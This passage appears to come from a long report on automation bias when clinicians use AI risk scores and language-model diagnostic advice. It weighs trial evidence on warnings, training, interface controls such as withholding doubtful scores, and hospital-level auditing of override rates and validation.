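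Equal responsibility clearly worsened calibration and may also have reduced accuracy. Liu and Wu suggest that people put in less effort when they share responsibility, but they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

The improvement in the dynamic group is unlikely to be due to chance, since its *p*-value of 0.004 would remain significant after a correction for all six comparisons between groups. Greater suspicion of the AI doesn't explain it, because physicians in this group agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than those in the control and full responsibility groups. Physicians in the equal responsibility group also did both more often but had the lowest accuracy, so the dynamic group may have been better at choosing when to change. Liu and Wu don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so we can't tell how much of any group's error came from following bad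 advice.

It is also unclear which part of the dynamic design helped. All three responsibility groups saw prompts, and physicians in every group could revise only when they disagreed with the AI. The benefit could have come from the timing of the cue, its wording, or the extra nudge to look again. Physicians knew what they had been told about responsibility, which may have affected how they revised. Liu and Wu recorded their plan publicly before collecting data but entered the trial in an official registry only afterwards. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias low but advised readers to assess claims about the main outcomes carefully.

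Even if the result holds up, hospitals could not easily copy this design for most risk scores, because software can detect a disagreement only if the clinician has recorded a judgment before seeing the score. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert usually hasn't recorded one.

### Accountability and liability

Telling people that they are responsible is different from making them expect to justify a decision. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people using automated aids in a simulated flight task made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This is encouraging, but a hospital, unlike researchers running a simulation, often doesn't know which decisions were right. It may therefore hold clinicians accountable for something easier to check, such as whether they responded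 to an alert.

In a 2023 pilot study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, six radiologists read chest X-rays with AI results, some of which were deliberately wrong. The wrong results misled the radiologists less when they believed the AI results would be deleted than when they believed the results would stay in the patient's file. One possible reason is that a stored result could be used against a radiologist who had overruled it. Six radiologists are too few to confirm the effect, but if it holds, it creates a problem for hospitals, which need to keep scores on file to learn how clinicians use them.

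Liability could therefore increase reliance on a score instead of reducing it. Liu and Wu note that placing most of the liability on individual clinicians may make them practise defensively. A pharmacist who already fears an investigation would then have more reason to follow a high score, whether or not she believes it.

When the score is low, the same fear might make her more careful, because the score would be a poor defence if she had ignored an obvious danger. So the effect of liability probably depends on which mistake a clinician expects to be held liable for. Liu and Wu's trial can't test this, because its patients were invented and the physicians couldn't be sued over them.

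### Training

A course can teach clinicians about automation bias in much more detail than a line of text on a screen can. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically.

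Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% for physicians given error-free recommendations and 73.3% for those given the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

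The errors probably did more harm on the cases where they appeared than these averages show, because only three of the second group's six recommendations contained errors. If the other three cases were unaffected, a difference of 14 points across all six means about 28 points on the three with errors. That figure still includes physicians who never looked at the advice.

Wrong advice still influenced physicians in the trial after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show how much the training helped, because it had no untrained physicians for comparison. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify*, every physician completed the training before the researchers assigned the groups.

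The study also had no group working without AI. The first group had correct advice on all six cases, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. The loss compared with working alone could be much smaller. The false mammogram categories described earlier had the same problem.

The course was also general. It taught physicians about language models as a class, whereas users of a risk score could learn what that particular score misses. For example, a doctor who knows that NarxCare's overdose score has no record of previous overdoses can ask the patient about them. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" gives the doctor nothing specific to ask. Training on the known failures of one score might work better than a general course, but none of these trials tested this.

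### Why a general statement might fail

A general warning applies equally to every score, so it doesn't help a clinician identify which one is wrong. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated at the end that 22% of its recommendations were wrong, which was close to the actual rate. They had still followed its wrong recommendations more often than students who were told the error rate at the start. People can know roughly how often a system fails and still not check its recommendation in a particular case.

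Checking also takes time. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' mental workload, and that clinicians may review its output less carefully to get that benefit. If clinicians fully check every score, as a statement may require, they lose some of the time the score was supposed to save.

Checking every score can take a lot of time. Suppose a score is wrong for 10 patients in 100, and a careful check takes ten minutes and exposes half of the errors. Checking everyone takes 1,000 minutes and catches five errors, or 200 minutes per error. Now suppose a cue flags ten patients, five of whom have wrong scores. Checking only those ten takes 100 minutes and catches two or three errors, or about 40 minutes per error. The clinician would miss more errors in total, but a busy clinician is far more likely to do ten checks than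 100.

There is some evidence that cues about an AI's reliability help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, AI-trained physicians scored 7.6 points higher when they saw ChatGPT's general accuracy together with a reliability rating for each recommendation, though the trial did not test the two cues separately.

Habituation is another likely problem. Students in the trial by Kıyak and colleagues saw a warning on three cases, and participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues saw one on four questions. A pharmacist may see the same sentence about NarxCare thousands of times. If ignoring it has no bad consequences, she will probably stop reading it, as nurses do with alerts that are usually false.

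A disclaimer might even increase trust. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found that some people took an AI disclaimer as a sign that the system was honest about its limits. The survey covered only 52 people and measured only what they said about their own reactions. Such ratings are unreliable, since participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5 on average even when the text had no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 for the version rated most influential.

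A sole-basis statement may be weaker than the warnings in these trials because it doesn't say that the score could be wrong. It may still help clinicians who distrust a score but are afraid to overrule it, though none of these trials measured that effect.

General statements probably have the best chance of working when clinicians trust a score too much, the message is still new to them, and a quick look can reveal a mistake. If a score uses another patient's blood result, for example, a clinician can see the error in the chart. An overdose forecast usually can't be checked this way, because a pharmacist can read the whole prescription record and still not be able to tell whether the patient is a false positive.

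## Controls at the moment of decision

Hospitals and software makers can change what a clinician sees or has to do while deciding about one patient, rather than rely on a general warning that leaves her to work out which scores are wrong. They can hide the score until she has formed a view, withhold scores that are probably wrong, show how reliable each score is, ask her to give a reason for her decision, or present the number differently. Each of these controls can cause new mistakes. Nearly all the evidence on them comes from experiments on diagnosis.

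### Asking for a judgment first

A clinician who records her own estimate before seeing the AI score can't anchor on the score when making that estimate, and she can then compare the two. The record also lets software detect a disagreement, as the responsibility prompts in Liu and Wu's trial did, and lets a hospital calculate the weight of advice for real patients.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared showing people an AI's answer before and after they made their own diagnosis. In one experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Some physicians gave their diagnoses alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise. Others saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered with it hidden. The researchers chose the images so that the AI would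 be right about 79% of the time. In a parallel experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether moles were harmless or melanoma.

According to the abstract, seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes among both physicians and laypeople when the AI was wrong. The detailed results are less clear, since final accuracy hardly differed between the two orders. The estimated difference was two percentage points for physicians (95% confidence interval from nine points in one direction to five in the other) and half a point for laypeople.

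Showing the AI first could do some harm even if average accuracy doesn't change, because people who follow the AI more become more accurate on the images it gets right and less accurate on the others. The researchers' main evidence that people do follow it more is the share of "deferential" participants, meaning those who were right only on images where the AI was right. Among physicians who saw an explanation written by a language model, that share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. But the experiment divided the physicians among eight groups, so 19 points is about four people. Among laypeople, the share rose by an average of 8.4 points, which could be due to chance.

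"Deferential" is also a doubtful label for these physicians, who put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time when working alone. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI would have a 78% chance (0.885 squared) of missing the diagnosis on both of two images that the AI got wrong, and so would probably count as deferential. The definition also includes weak diagnosticians, which partly explains why deferential participants did worse on their own.

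Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary by the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, also reports that physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw it first, but adds that their accuracy held steady when its advice was bad. Xu and colleagues found no clear improvement in the final diagnoses, so they go too far in calling their results clear evidence for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first.

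The physicians' steady accuracy offers limited reassurance, because a group that is right only 11.5% of the time has little accuracy to lose. With the AI's help, they put the right diagnosis first about 33% of the time and included it among their three about 60% of the time. If they had copied the AI, they would have been right on nearly 80% of the images. Some of their apparent resistance to bad advice was probably a tendency to rely too little on the AI even when it was right.

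The experiment also compared four ways of presenting the AI's answer: a bare prediction with a confidence level, a heat map, a set of similar images, and a written explanation from a language model. Written explanations had the largest effect on laypeople. They raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong, compared with 8.6 and 14.6 for the bare prediction.

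Physicians seemed to gain least from the written explanations. Zewe reports in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they did best with the prediction alone, but the preprint doesn't establish this. Written explanations were 8.1 points less helpful than the prediction alone, with a confidence interval from 20.7 points less helpful to 4.4 points more. The explanations seemed to make physicians' confidence more realistic. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with them and 0.08 without any AI, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

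Making a judgment before seeing the score is not strong protection against a wrong score. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, all participants answered before seeing any advice. Without a reminder, they still gave up their own answers to the logic questions more than half the time when the advice was wrong. Committing to an answer may also strengthen confirmation bias, leading a doctor who has written "low risk" to defend that view against a correct score.

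Withholding a score until the clinician has made a first judgment suits some scores better than others. Pharmacy software could show the prescription records first and reveal the overdose score only after the pharmacist enters a provisional decision. NarxCare instead puts its scores above the records. A sepsis alert can't wait for a first judgment, because it is meant to draw attention to a patient nobody may be thinking about.

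### Withholding doubtful scores

In selective prediction, the system withholds its output on cases where it is likely to be wrong and notifies the clinician. Developers usually test this design by simulation. They assume that a clinician who gets no score will decide as she would have without AI, then calculate how many errors the design would prevent.

Jabbour's group tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They had 259 clinicians in nine US states each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure based on real patients. For each case, the clinician estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, the standard treatments for the three. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, the software scored each condition from 0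 to 100, and three of those six included at least one score the researchers had classed as harmful.

About half the clinicians saw every score. For the rest, the software replaced the harmful scores with the message "the model defers to you" and showed the other scores as usual. Before starting, these clinicians had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

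The table covers only the decisions for which the software's score was harmful.

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when treatment was not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when treatment was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnosed a condition the patient did not have | 28% | 44% | 21% |
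| Missed a condition the patient had | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the incorrect scores eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed it, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant increase. The researchers point out that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in respiratory failure. A patient with pneumonia, for example, can deteriorate quickly without antibiotics.

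The results for diagnosis are more favourable to withholding. It brought diagnostic accuracy, the study's preregistered main outcome, back almost to the level without AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but that could be due to chance. The evidence against withholding therefore comes from the treatment decisions, which the researchers emphasise because treatment is what affects the patient.

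The researchers suggest that some clinicians undertreated when the software gave no opinion because they took the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. The remaining scores may also have drawn their attention. If the screen marks heart failure as likely and leaves pneumonia blank, the doctor may attribute the patient's breathlessness to heart failure and stop looking for other causes. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

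Experience with decision support may help clinicians avoid missing treatments when they use AI. Missed treatments were two points higher with AI than without it among clinicians who had used decision support before, and 13 points higher among those who had not. But this comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians.

A blank risk score can be informative. Suppose the average patient's risk of sepsis is 1%, and the software withholds every estimate between 5% and 20% because it is too uncertain to act on. Any patient with a blank then has an estimated risk at least five times the average, and a nurse who reads the blank as "nothing to report" would wrongly treat that patient as low-risk.

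The trial also used a filter that no hospital could have, because the researchers looked up the patients' true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. They added some noise by withholding a few correct scores, but about 89% of the withheld scores were wrong. They wanted to study how clinicians respond to a missing score without a poor filter complicating the results.

A real filter cannot identify wrong scores with certainty. Suppose scores are wrong for 20 patients in 100, and the filter withholds 12 of those 20 along with 16 of the 80 correct scores. In the trial, withholding a wrong score raised treatment accuracy from 50% to 55%, and showing a correct one raised it from 76% to 81%. On those figures, withholding helps overall only if more than half of the withheld scores are wrong. Here 16 of the 28 are correct, so the filter would do slightly more harm than good.

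The diagnostic results give a lower threshold. Withholding a wrong score was worth nine points and seeing a correct one was worth six, so a filter breaks even when 40% of the scores it withholds are wrong. The invented filter would just pass, since 43% of its withheld scores are wrong. Both calculations are optimistic because they assume that a clinician who gets a blank in place of a correct score does as well as she would without AI.

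### Marking how reliable each score is

A less drastic option is to show every score with a cue indicating how far to trust it. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested such a cue in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the June 2026 trial mentioned in the previous section. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in the recommendations for three of the cases.

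A random half of the physicians saw two additional cues. One showed how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, to give them a realistic expectation. The other was a rating of the recommendation for the current case, averaged from three language models of different families and shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. Reviewers who did not know which physicians had seen the cues then scored everyone's diagnostic reasoning.

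Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 15 points on those cases. In the earlier trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, scores across six cases were 14 points lower with flawed advice than with error-free advice. The cues might therefore recover about half of that loss, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

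The obvious danger is a misleading green light, and the trial's published summary gives no separate result for cases where the light was wrong. Citations made physicians far more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one. A green light beside a wrong recommendation could be just as persuasive, because it seems to show that someone has already checked the recommendation.

Averaging three models reduces this danger only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each model misses a dangerous recommendation 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same one less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they learned the same error from similar medical texts, all three could miss it up to 20% of the time. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than errors that language models make on their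 own.

The cue was also more useful in this mix of cases because half of the recommendations were wrong. When software is right 95% of the time, a physician has fewer errors to catch, and each false red light makes her do an unnecessary check or doubt good advice.

An overdose score needs a different kind of cue, because nobody can look up whether a 7% forecast is correct. The software could report problems with its inputs, such as a missing blood test or a patient unlike those in the training data. A doctor who reads "This score does not include hospital records from before 2024" knows exactly what to look for. She still has the score, which avoids some of the problems of leaving it blank, but she may anchor on it.

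### Requiring a reason

"Cognitive forcing" designs interrupt a quick judgment and make a person think. Examples include a delay before the AI's answer appears, a button the user must press to see it, and a requirement that the user answer first. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, laypeople choosing healthier ingredients for meals followed wrong AI advice less often with such designs than with ordinary explanations. They also tended to dislike the designs that helped most. Hospitals would face the same trade-off, and their users would be busier.

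Disagreeing with an AI may take more effort than agreeing. In an eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, dermatologists' eyes stopped on more points when they disagreed with the AI, which the researchers interpret as a sign of mental load. Difficult images could cause both the disagreement and the extra looking. But if disagreeing does take more effort, a form that appears only when a clinician overrides a score adds to that effort and makes accepting the score easier by comparison.

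The best evidence on requiring clinicians to write down their reasons comes from a trial of opioid prescribing that did not involve a risk score. In *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing*, Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 48 primary care practices to four groups. Clinicians in the first group had to justify a new opioid prescription, those in the second received monthly emails comparing them with their colleagues, those in the third had both, and those in the fourth had neither. Every clinician saw prescribing guidelines in the record system. The trial covered 22,616 patients with acute pain who had not been taking opioids.

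| Group | Patients who received an opioid at the first visit |
|---|---|
| Neither | 4.2% |
| Written justification | 3.6% |
| Comparison emails | 2.6% |
| Both | 1.9% |

The emails reduced prescribing, but the justification prompt had no statistically significant effect. Its adjusted odds ratio was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 1.18), so the odds of a prescription could have fallen by about half or risen by nearly a fifth. There were so few prescriptions to begin with that a useful effect could easily have gone undetected. The emails also reduced the number of patients who went on to take opioids for more than three months, while the justification prompt had no significant effect on that number.

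A trial now under way adds the missing risk score. Gellad, Chen and colleagues describe its design in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*. Their model estimates the risk of an overdose in the next three months for primary care patients at UPMC, a Pennsylvania-based health system. It flags patients whose estimated risk meets or exceeds the cutoff for the top 7.5% of its training group.

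The researchers randomly assigned 181 practices to one of three arms. Clinicians in the first arm work as usual. In the second, they see a flag at the side of the screen, with more information if they hover over it. In the third, they see the flag and get prompts. One prompt offers a naloxone order that goes through unless the clinician changes it. The others are requests for a brief written reason when a clinician starts an opioid for a flagged patient, orders more than the equivalent of 50 milligrams of morphine a day, or combines an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a sedative that makes an overdose more dangerous.

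Comparing the second and third arms will show what the prompts add to the flag. Clinicians rarely acted on the side panel in Vanderbilt's suicide-screening trial, which gives some reason to expect little from a flag alone. Gellad and colleagues were more hopeful when they planned the size of their trial, assuming that 12% of patients would have naloxone under usual care, 17.3% with the flag, and 20.7% with the flag and prompts. They enrolled 798 patients for the main analysis between March and May 2025 and expect results by mid-2027.

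A clinician can dismiss a prompt without giving a reason, but it returns at the next visit that meets the criteria. If she enters a reason, it does not reappear for three months. This should limit alert fatigue, but it also lets her avoid explaining herself by dismissing the prompt every time.

The prompts require an explanation only when a doctor goes against the flag, which is a more serious limitation when the concern is over-reliance. She has to explain why she is giving an opioid to a flagged patient, but not why she is refusing or stopping one, so following the flag is the easiest response even when it is false.

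The trial's measure of success has the same bias. At four months, each patient gets one point for having naloxone, one for an opioid dose under 50 milligrams a day, and one for not combining an opioid with a benzodiazepine. A patient who takes no opioids automatically gets the last two, so a falsely flagged patient's score can rise when a doctor stops a medicine the patient needs. The researchers will also count emergency visits and hospital stays, but the protocol lists no measure of pain. The trial should show whether the prompts change prescribing, but it won't show whether doctors have become better at telling true flags from false ones.

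A hospital or pharmacy worried about wrongful refusals could reverse the prompt, so that staff must give a reason when they withhold a medicine from a flagged patient. But a pharmacist with a queue might then dispense a dangerous combination to avoid filling in the form.

The written reason might also be of little value. As the example with 97 refusals showed, a clinician can record a sound reason for a decision that the score caused. A "why?" box will produce more such reasons, and some clinicians will paste in the same phrase each time. It would be more useful to ask what the clinician knows that the score does not include. That question has no stock answer, and a blank reply would at least show that the clinician had nothing to add.

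### Showing the score differently

People often misread a risk because of how the screen presents it. For example, they may take the sepsis score of 40 to mean a 40% chance, which it does not, or misread the overdose score's "73% precision". A flag could instead give the risk as a natural frequency, which is a count of people. For the invented population used earlier, it could be worded "of 100 patients flagged here, about 8 have the condition".

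In the 1990s, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that physicians calculated a positive predictive value correctly much more often when given natural frequencies instead of percentages. Natural frequencies are therefore a sensible default for explaining a flag. But the physicians were only doing a calculation, and there seems to be no trial of whether natural frequencies help clinicians decide when to follow a risk score.

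The sentence on the screen must also be accurate for the local health system. The positive predictive value of the Epic sepsis model varied so much among health systems that a figure from one could be wrong by a factor of two at another. Even with an accurate figure, a tired nurse may take "92 of 100 flagged patients do not have the condition" as permission to dismiss the alert. The wording of an error rate seemed to matter in Vicente and Matute's first experiment, and here it could make clinicians too distrustful.

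A range shows how uncertain an estimate is. If a risk of 7.5% comes from 1,070 similar patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 9%, but if it comes from only 100, the interval runs from about 4% to 14%. A doctor who would treat at 10% can rely more on the first estimate than the second.

But this kind of interval covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of past patients. If the software has another patient's blood result or lacks a record of a previous overdose, the range can be narrow and still miss the true risk. A wide range might also let a clinician pick whichever end supports the decision she already prefers. Parikh and colleagues found that a range of survival times influenced oncologists, but they did not test whether a wrong range would too.

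Listing the facts behind a score gives the clinician something to check. A pharmacist who sees "17 prescribers in one year" can ask whether the patient attends a large clinic, a more specific question than a score of 671 allows. The list also makes it easier to avoid counting a fact twice, as long as she realises that the score already includes the listed facts. If she treats them as additional evidence, the list will make double counting worse.

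Evidence on explanations is mixed. In the eye-tracking study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had an average accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with plain AI support and 82.7% when the AI also explained its predictions. The gain was statistically significant but uneven. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The average gain can't show whether explanations helped dermatologists reject wrong predictions or only made them accept right ones.

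These dermatologists were specialists judging features they see every day. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the hospital clinicians who saw heat maps were not radiologists, and the heat maps did not clearly protect them. An explanation is probably most useful to someone who could have found the fault without it, but more slowly. A plain list of prescriptions may therefore help a pharmacist more than a description of how the algorithm weighs them.

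### The controls compared

The time costs in the table are judgments, since these trials did not set out to measure them in ordinary care.

| Control | Error it can reduce | Error it can add | Time needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment before score | Anchoring on a wrong score | Clinging to a wrong first answer | An extra step for every patient | Weak. Xu and colleagues found signs of more deference when the AI came first, but no clear difference in final accuracy |
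| Withholding doubtful scores | Following wrong scores, especially into unnecessary treatment | Missed treatment, and loss of correct scores | Little, though clinicians rated cases as slightly harder | Moderate for an almost perfect filter, in one trial with 259 clinicians. Untested with a realistic one |
| Reliability cue for each case | Following wrong advice | Trusting a wrong recommendation with a green light | A glance, plus a check of doubtful cases | Promising but limited to one trial with 72 physicians and planted errors |
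| Written reason | Hasty decisions of whichever kind requires the reason | A push towards the option that needs no reason, and empty explanations | A sentence for each prompt | Weak. Kraemer and colleagues found no clear effect on prescribing. Gellad and colleagues expect results on overdose flags in 2027 |
| Natural frequency or range | Misreading the size or certainty of a risk | Dismissing true flags, or trusting a narrow range around a wrong estimate | Almost none | Good for natural frequencies in calculations, but apparently none for decisions with risk scores |
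| Contributing facts or explanation | Following a score whose grounds do not fit the patient | Counting a fact twice, or believing a plausible but wrong explanation | Seconds to minutes of reading | Mixed. A small gain for dermatologists, no clear protection from heat maps |

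## Controls in the hospital or insurer

A clinician can't tell from her own cases whether a sole-basis statement is true. She sees one patient at a time and may believe she weighed everything. Only the hospital or insurer can compare thousands of decisions and estimate how many the score changed.

A clinician can't easily tell whether a risk score works well. Sánchez says that hundreds of US hospitals adopted the original Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had an AUC of only 0.63. It missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

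### Deciding what the score may do

An institution should start by listing the decisions a score may inform and those it may never trigger. For an overdose score, the list could follow the earlier distinction between offering naloxone and refusing a medicine. The institution also has to make its software match the list, because a policy against automatic refusals achieves little if a high score blocks the prescription until the doctor phones someone for approval.

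The policy should give clinicians a task they have time to do. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises law professor Nicholson Price's proposal that hospitals define clear and limited roles for clinicians who oversee AI, because rushed care leaves little time for careful oversight. For example, the policy could ask clinicians to check that the blood results belong to the patient, rather than telling them to use their judgment.

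The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health organisations and technology companies, has a tool for rating how risky an AI system is to patients. One of its 11 factors is human review. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) rates a system as low-risk on this factor if a relevant expert always reviews its output before anyone acts on it. A hospital that gives this rating is assuming that the reviewers catch errors. It would be safer to rate the factor as medium until a test shows that they do.

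### Running the score unseen

The hospital then needs to validate the score on its own patients, ideally in a silent run, in which the software calculates scores that nobody treating the patients sees. Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues (2025) describe a plan for one in *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools*. Emergency nurses in Singapore sort patients into four categories of urgency. A new score, SERP, estimates a patient's risk of dying and outperformed these categories on past records. Its developers proposed calculating it for six months while nurses worked as usual without seeing it.

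A silent run is the best time to measure accuracy, because the score can't yet affect what happens to patients. Once clinicians act on a score, their response can make a false flag look correct, as in the earlier example of street drugs, or make a correct flag look like a false alarm, as in the example of early sepsis treatment.

The run has to last long enough to include a reasonable number of events. If 1% of patients develop sepsis, a hospital needs 10,000 admissions to see 100 cases. Even then, if the score flags 60 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is about 50% to 70%. A small rural hospital might wait years for 100 cases.

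Validation can also go wrong if the hospital tests the score against the wrong outcome. Sánchez describes an audit, based on the records of 49,618 patients at one academic hospital, of commercial software that selected patients for extra care. The software used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Because less is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, it overlooked many Black patients who needed help. A hospital that had checked only how well the software predicted spending could have concluded that it worked.

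### Setting the threshold

For a well-calibrated score, the threshold should depend on how bad each kind of error is. Acting on a flag makes sense when the patient's risk is greater than

harm of a false flag / (harm of a false flag + harm of a missed case)

If failing to offer naloxone to someone who will overdose is 99 times as bad as offering it unnecessarily, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. If wrongly refusing a patient pain medicine is a quarter as bad as missing an overdose, the threshold for refusal is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Patients flagged by Epic's opioid score, about 7% of whom had a diagnosis or overdose within a year, would qualify on average for the naloxone but not the refusal. (The second calculation also assumes that refusing the medicine would prevent the overdose, which is doubtful.)

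A hospital that doesn't decide how to weigh missed deaths against false flags will adopt someone else's weighting. Researchers found that a SERP score of 26 out of 59 gave the best combination of sensitivity and specificity. Choosing a threshold by maximising the sum of the two gives equal weight to a percentage point of each. If 2% of patients died, this method would treat a missed death as 49 times as bad as a false flag, because there are 49 survivors for every death. That ratio might be reasonable in an emergency department, but the hospital should decide whether it is.

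### What an override rate of 2% means

Once the score is live, the easiest thing to count is overrides. In this hypothetical example, clinicians at two hospitals override 2% of scores:

| | Excellent score, careful review | Poor score, no real review |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong scores | 20 | 200 |
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong scores overridden | 18 | 4 |
| Wrong scores followed | 2 | 196 |

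At the second hospital, clinicians override scores roughly at random, so they correct four of the 200 errors by luck. A manager who looked only at the override rate couldn't distinguish the two hospitals. One hospital could shift from the first kind to the second without its override rate changing. AHRQ notes that people become less vigilant when a system rarely makes mistakes, so staff might stop checking the score during the years when it works well and fail to notice when it deteriorates.

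A hospital could tell the difference by asking an independent clinician, who hasn't seen the scores, to review 100 of the cases where staff followed them. She would expect to find about 20 wrong scores at the second hospital and probably none at the first. The review works best for diagnoses, because for a forecast she can check only the inputs and whether the decision was reasonable.

A hospital can learn more by recording the clinician's judgment before and after the score than by tracking the override rate alone. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning* reports a suggestion from people interviewed about AI in the National Health Service (NHS) that the hospital keep the clinician's first assessment, the AI's prediction and the final decision. If clinicians first disagreed with the score in 300 of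 1,000 cases, then changed their decision to match it in 280 of them, the override rate would still be 2%, but clinicians would have given way in 93% of disagreements. The score probably would have changed a large share of those 280 decisions, though some would have changed on a second look anyway.

The interviewees also warned that recording must not become a burden and wanted it to be as automatic as possible. A hospital could ask clinicians to record a judgment before seeing the score in a random tenth of cases. The records would still be imperfect, because a clinician who knows the score is coming may not think hard about her first answer.

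Hospitals and insurers also need to sort overrides by direction. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a hiring manager who carefully considers the successful candidate's application but rejects a low-scoring candidate with a click. The same could happen at an insurer. Suppose software recommends 500 approvals and 500 refusals, and reviewers overturn 75 of the approvals but only five of the refusals. The overall override rate of 8% looks healthy, but the reviewers have used their independent judgement almost entirely to refuse more cases.

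Comparing override rates between groups of clinicians can show where to investigate, for instance if new nurses almost never override a score that experienced nurses often reject. Comparisons between groups of patients are harder to interpret. If a score underestimates how ill Black patients are, clinicians who are correcting the error should override low scores more often for them than for white patients, so equal override rates would suggest that the error is going uncorrected. Rates for small groups are also unreliable, because a single override among 50 patients changes the rate by 2 percentage points.

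### Hiding the score

The most direct way for a hospital to measure how many decisions a score changes is to hide it from clinicians for randomly chosen patients, weeks or sites and compare decisions made with and without it, as in the earlier example with 97 refusals. The hospital would need about 290 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 20% to 30%. It would need more if it randomised whole sites, because patients at one site tend to resemble each other and see the same staff.

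Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues argue that a conventional randomised trial of SERP is not feasible. Singapore's rules allow researchers to skip consent in an emergency only if two senior physicians certify it, and randomising each patient could delay triage. The score also covers only the risk of death, while nurses consider much more. These are good reasons not to randomise patients on arrival or test the score against nurses' judgement. They are weaker objections to showing nurses the score in some weeks and not others, which takes no time at the bedside, though the hospital would still need ethical approval.

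Hiding a useful score could also harm patients, but showing a score to everyone is risky too if nobody knows whether it helps. The hospital can limit the danger by keeping the test short and stopping early if patients in one group do worse. UPMC's trial of overdose flags, described in the previous section, includes practices that work as usual without the flag, so a large health system can evidently run a comparison like this.

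The difference in refusal rates shows how much the score influenced decisions, but not whether that influence was good. To find that out, the hospital has to follow both groups and count overdoses, cases of untreated pain and any other outcomes the decision affects.

### Planting errors

A hospital can also test whether clinicians catch wrong scores by planting some in simulated records. In a hypothetical test, clinicians work through realistic cases in a training copy of the record system and catch 30 of 50 planted errors. That is 60%, and the 95% confidence interval is

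0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50)

or roughly 46% to 74%. The hospital can be fairly confident that its clinicians don't catch 90% of such errors, so it should not describe their review as a reliable safeguard. It can't tell whether the true figure is 50% or 70%. Narrowing the interval to five points on each side would take about 370 planted errors. If ten clinicians each saw five of the 50 errors, the real uncertainty is also somewhat larger than the formula gives, because one careless clinician can account for several misses.

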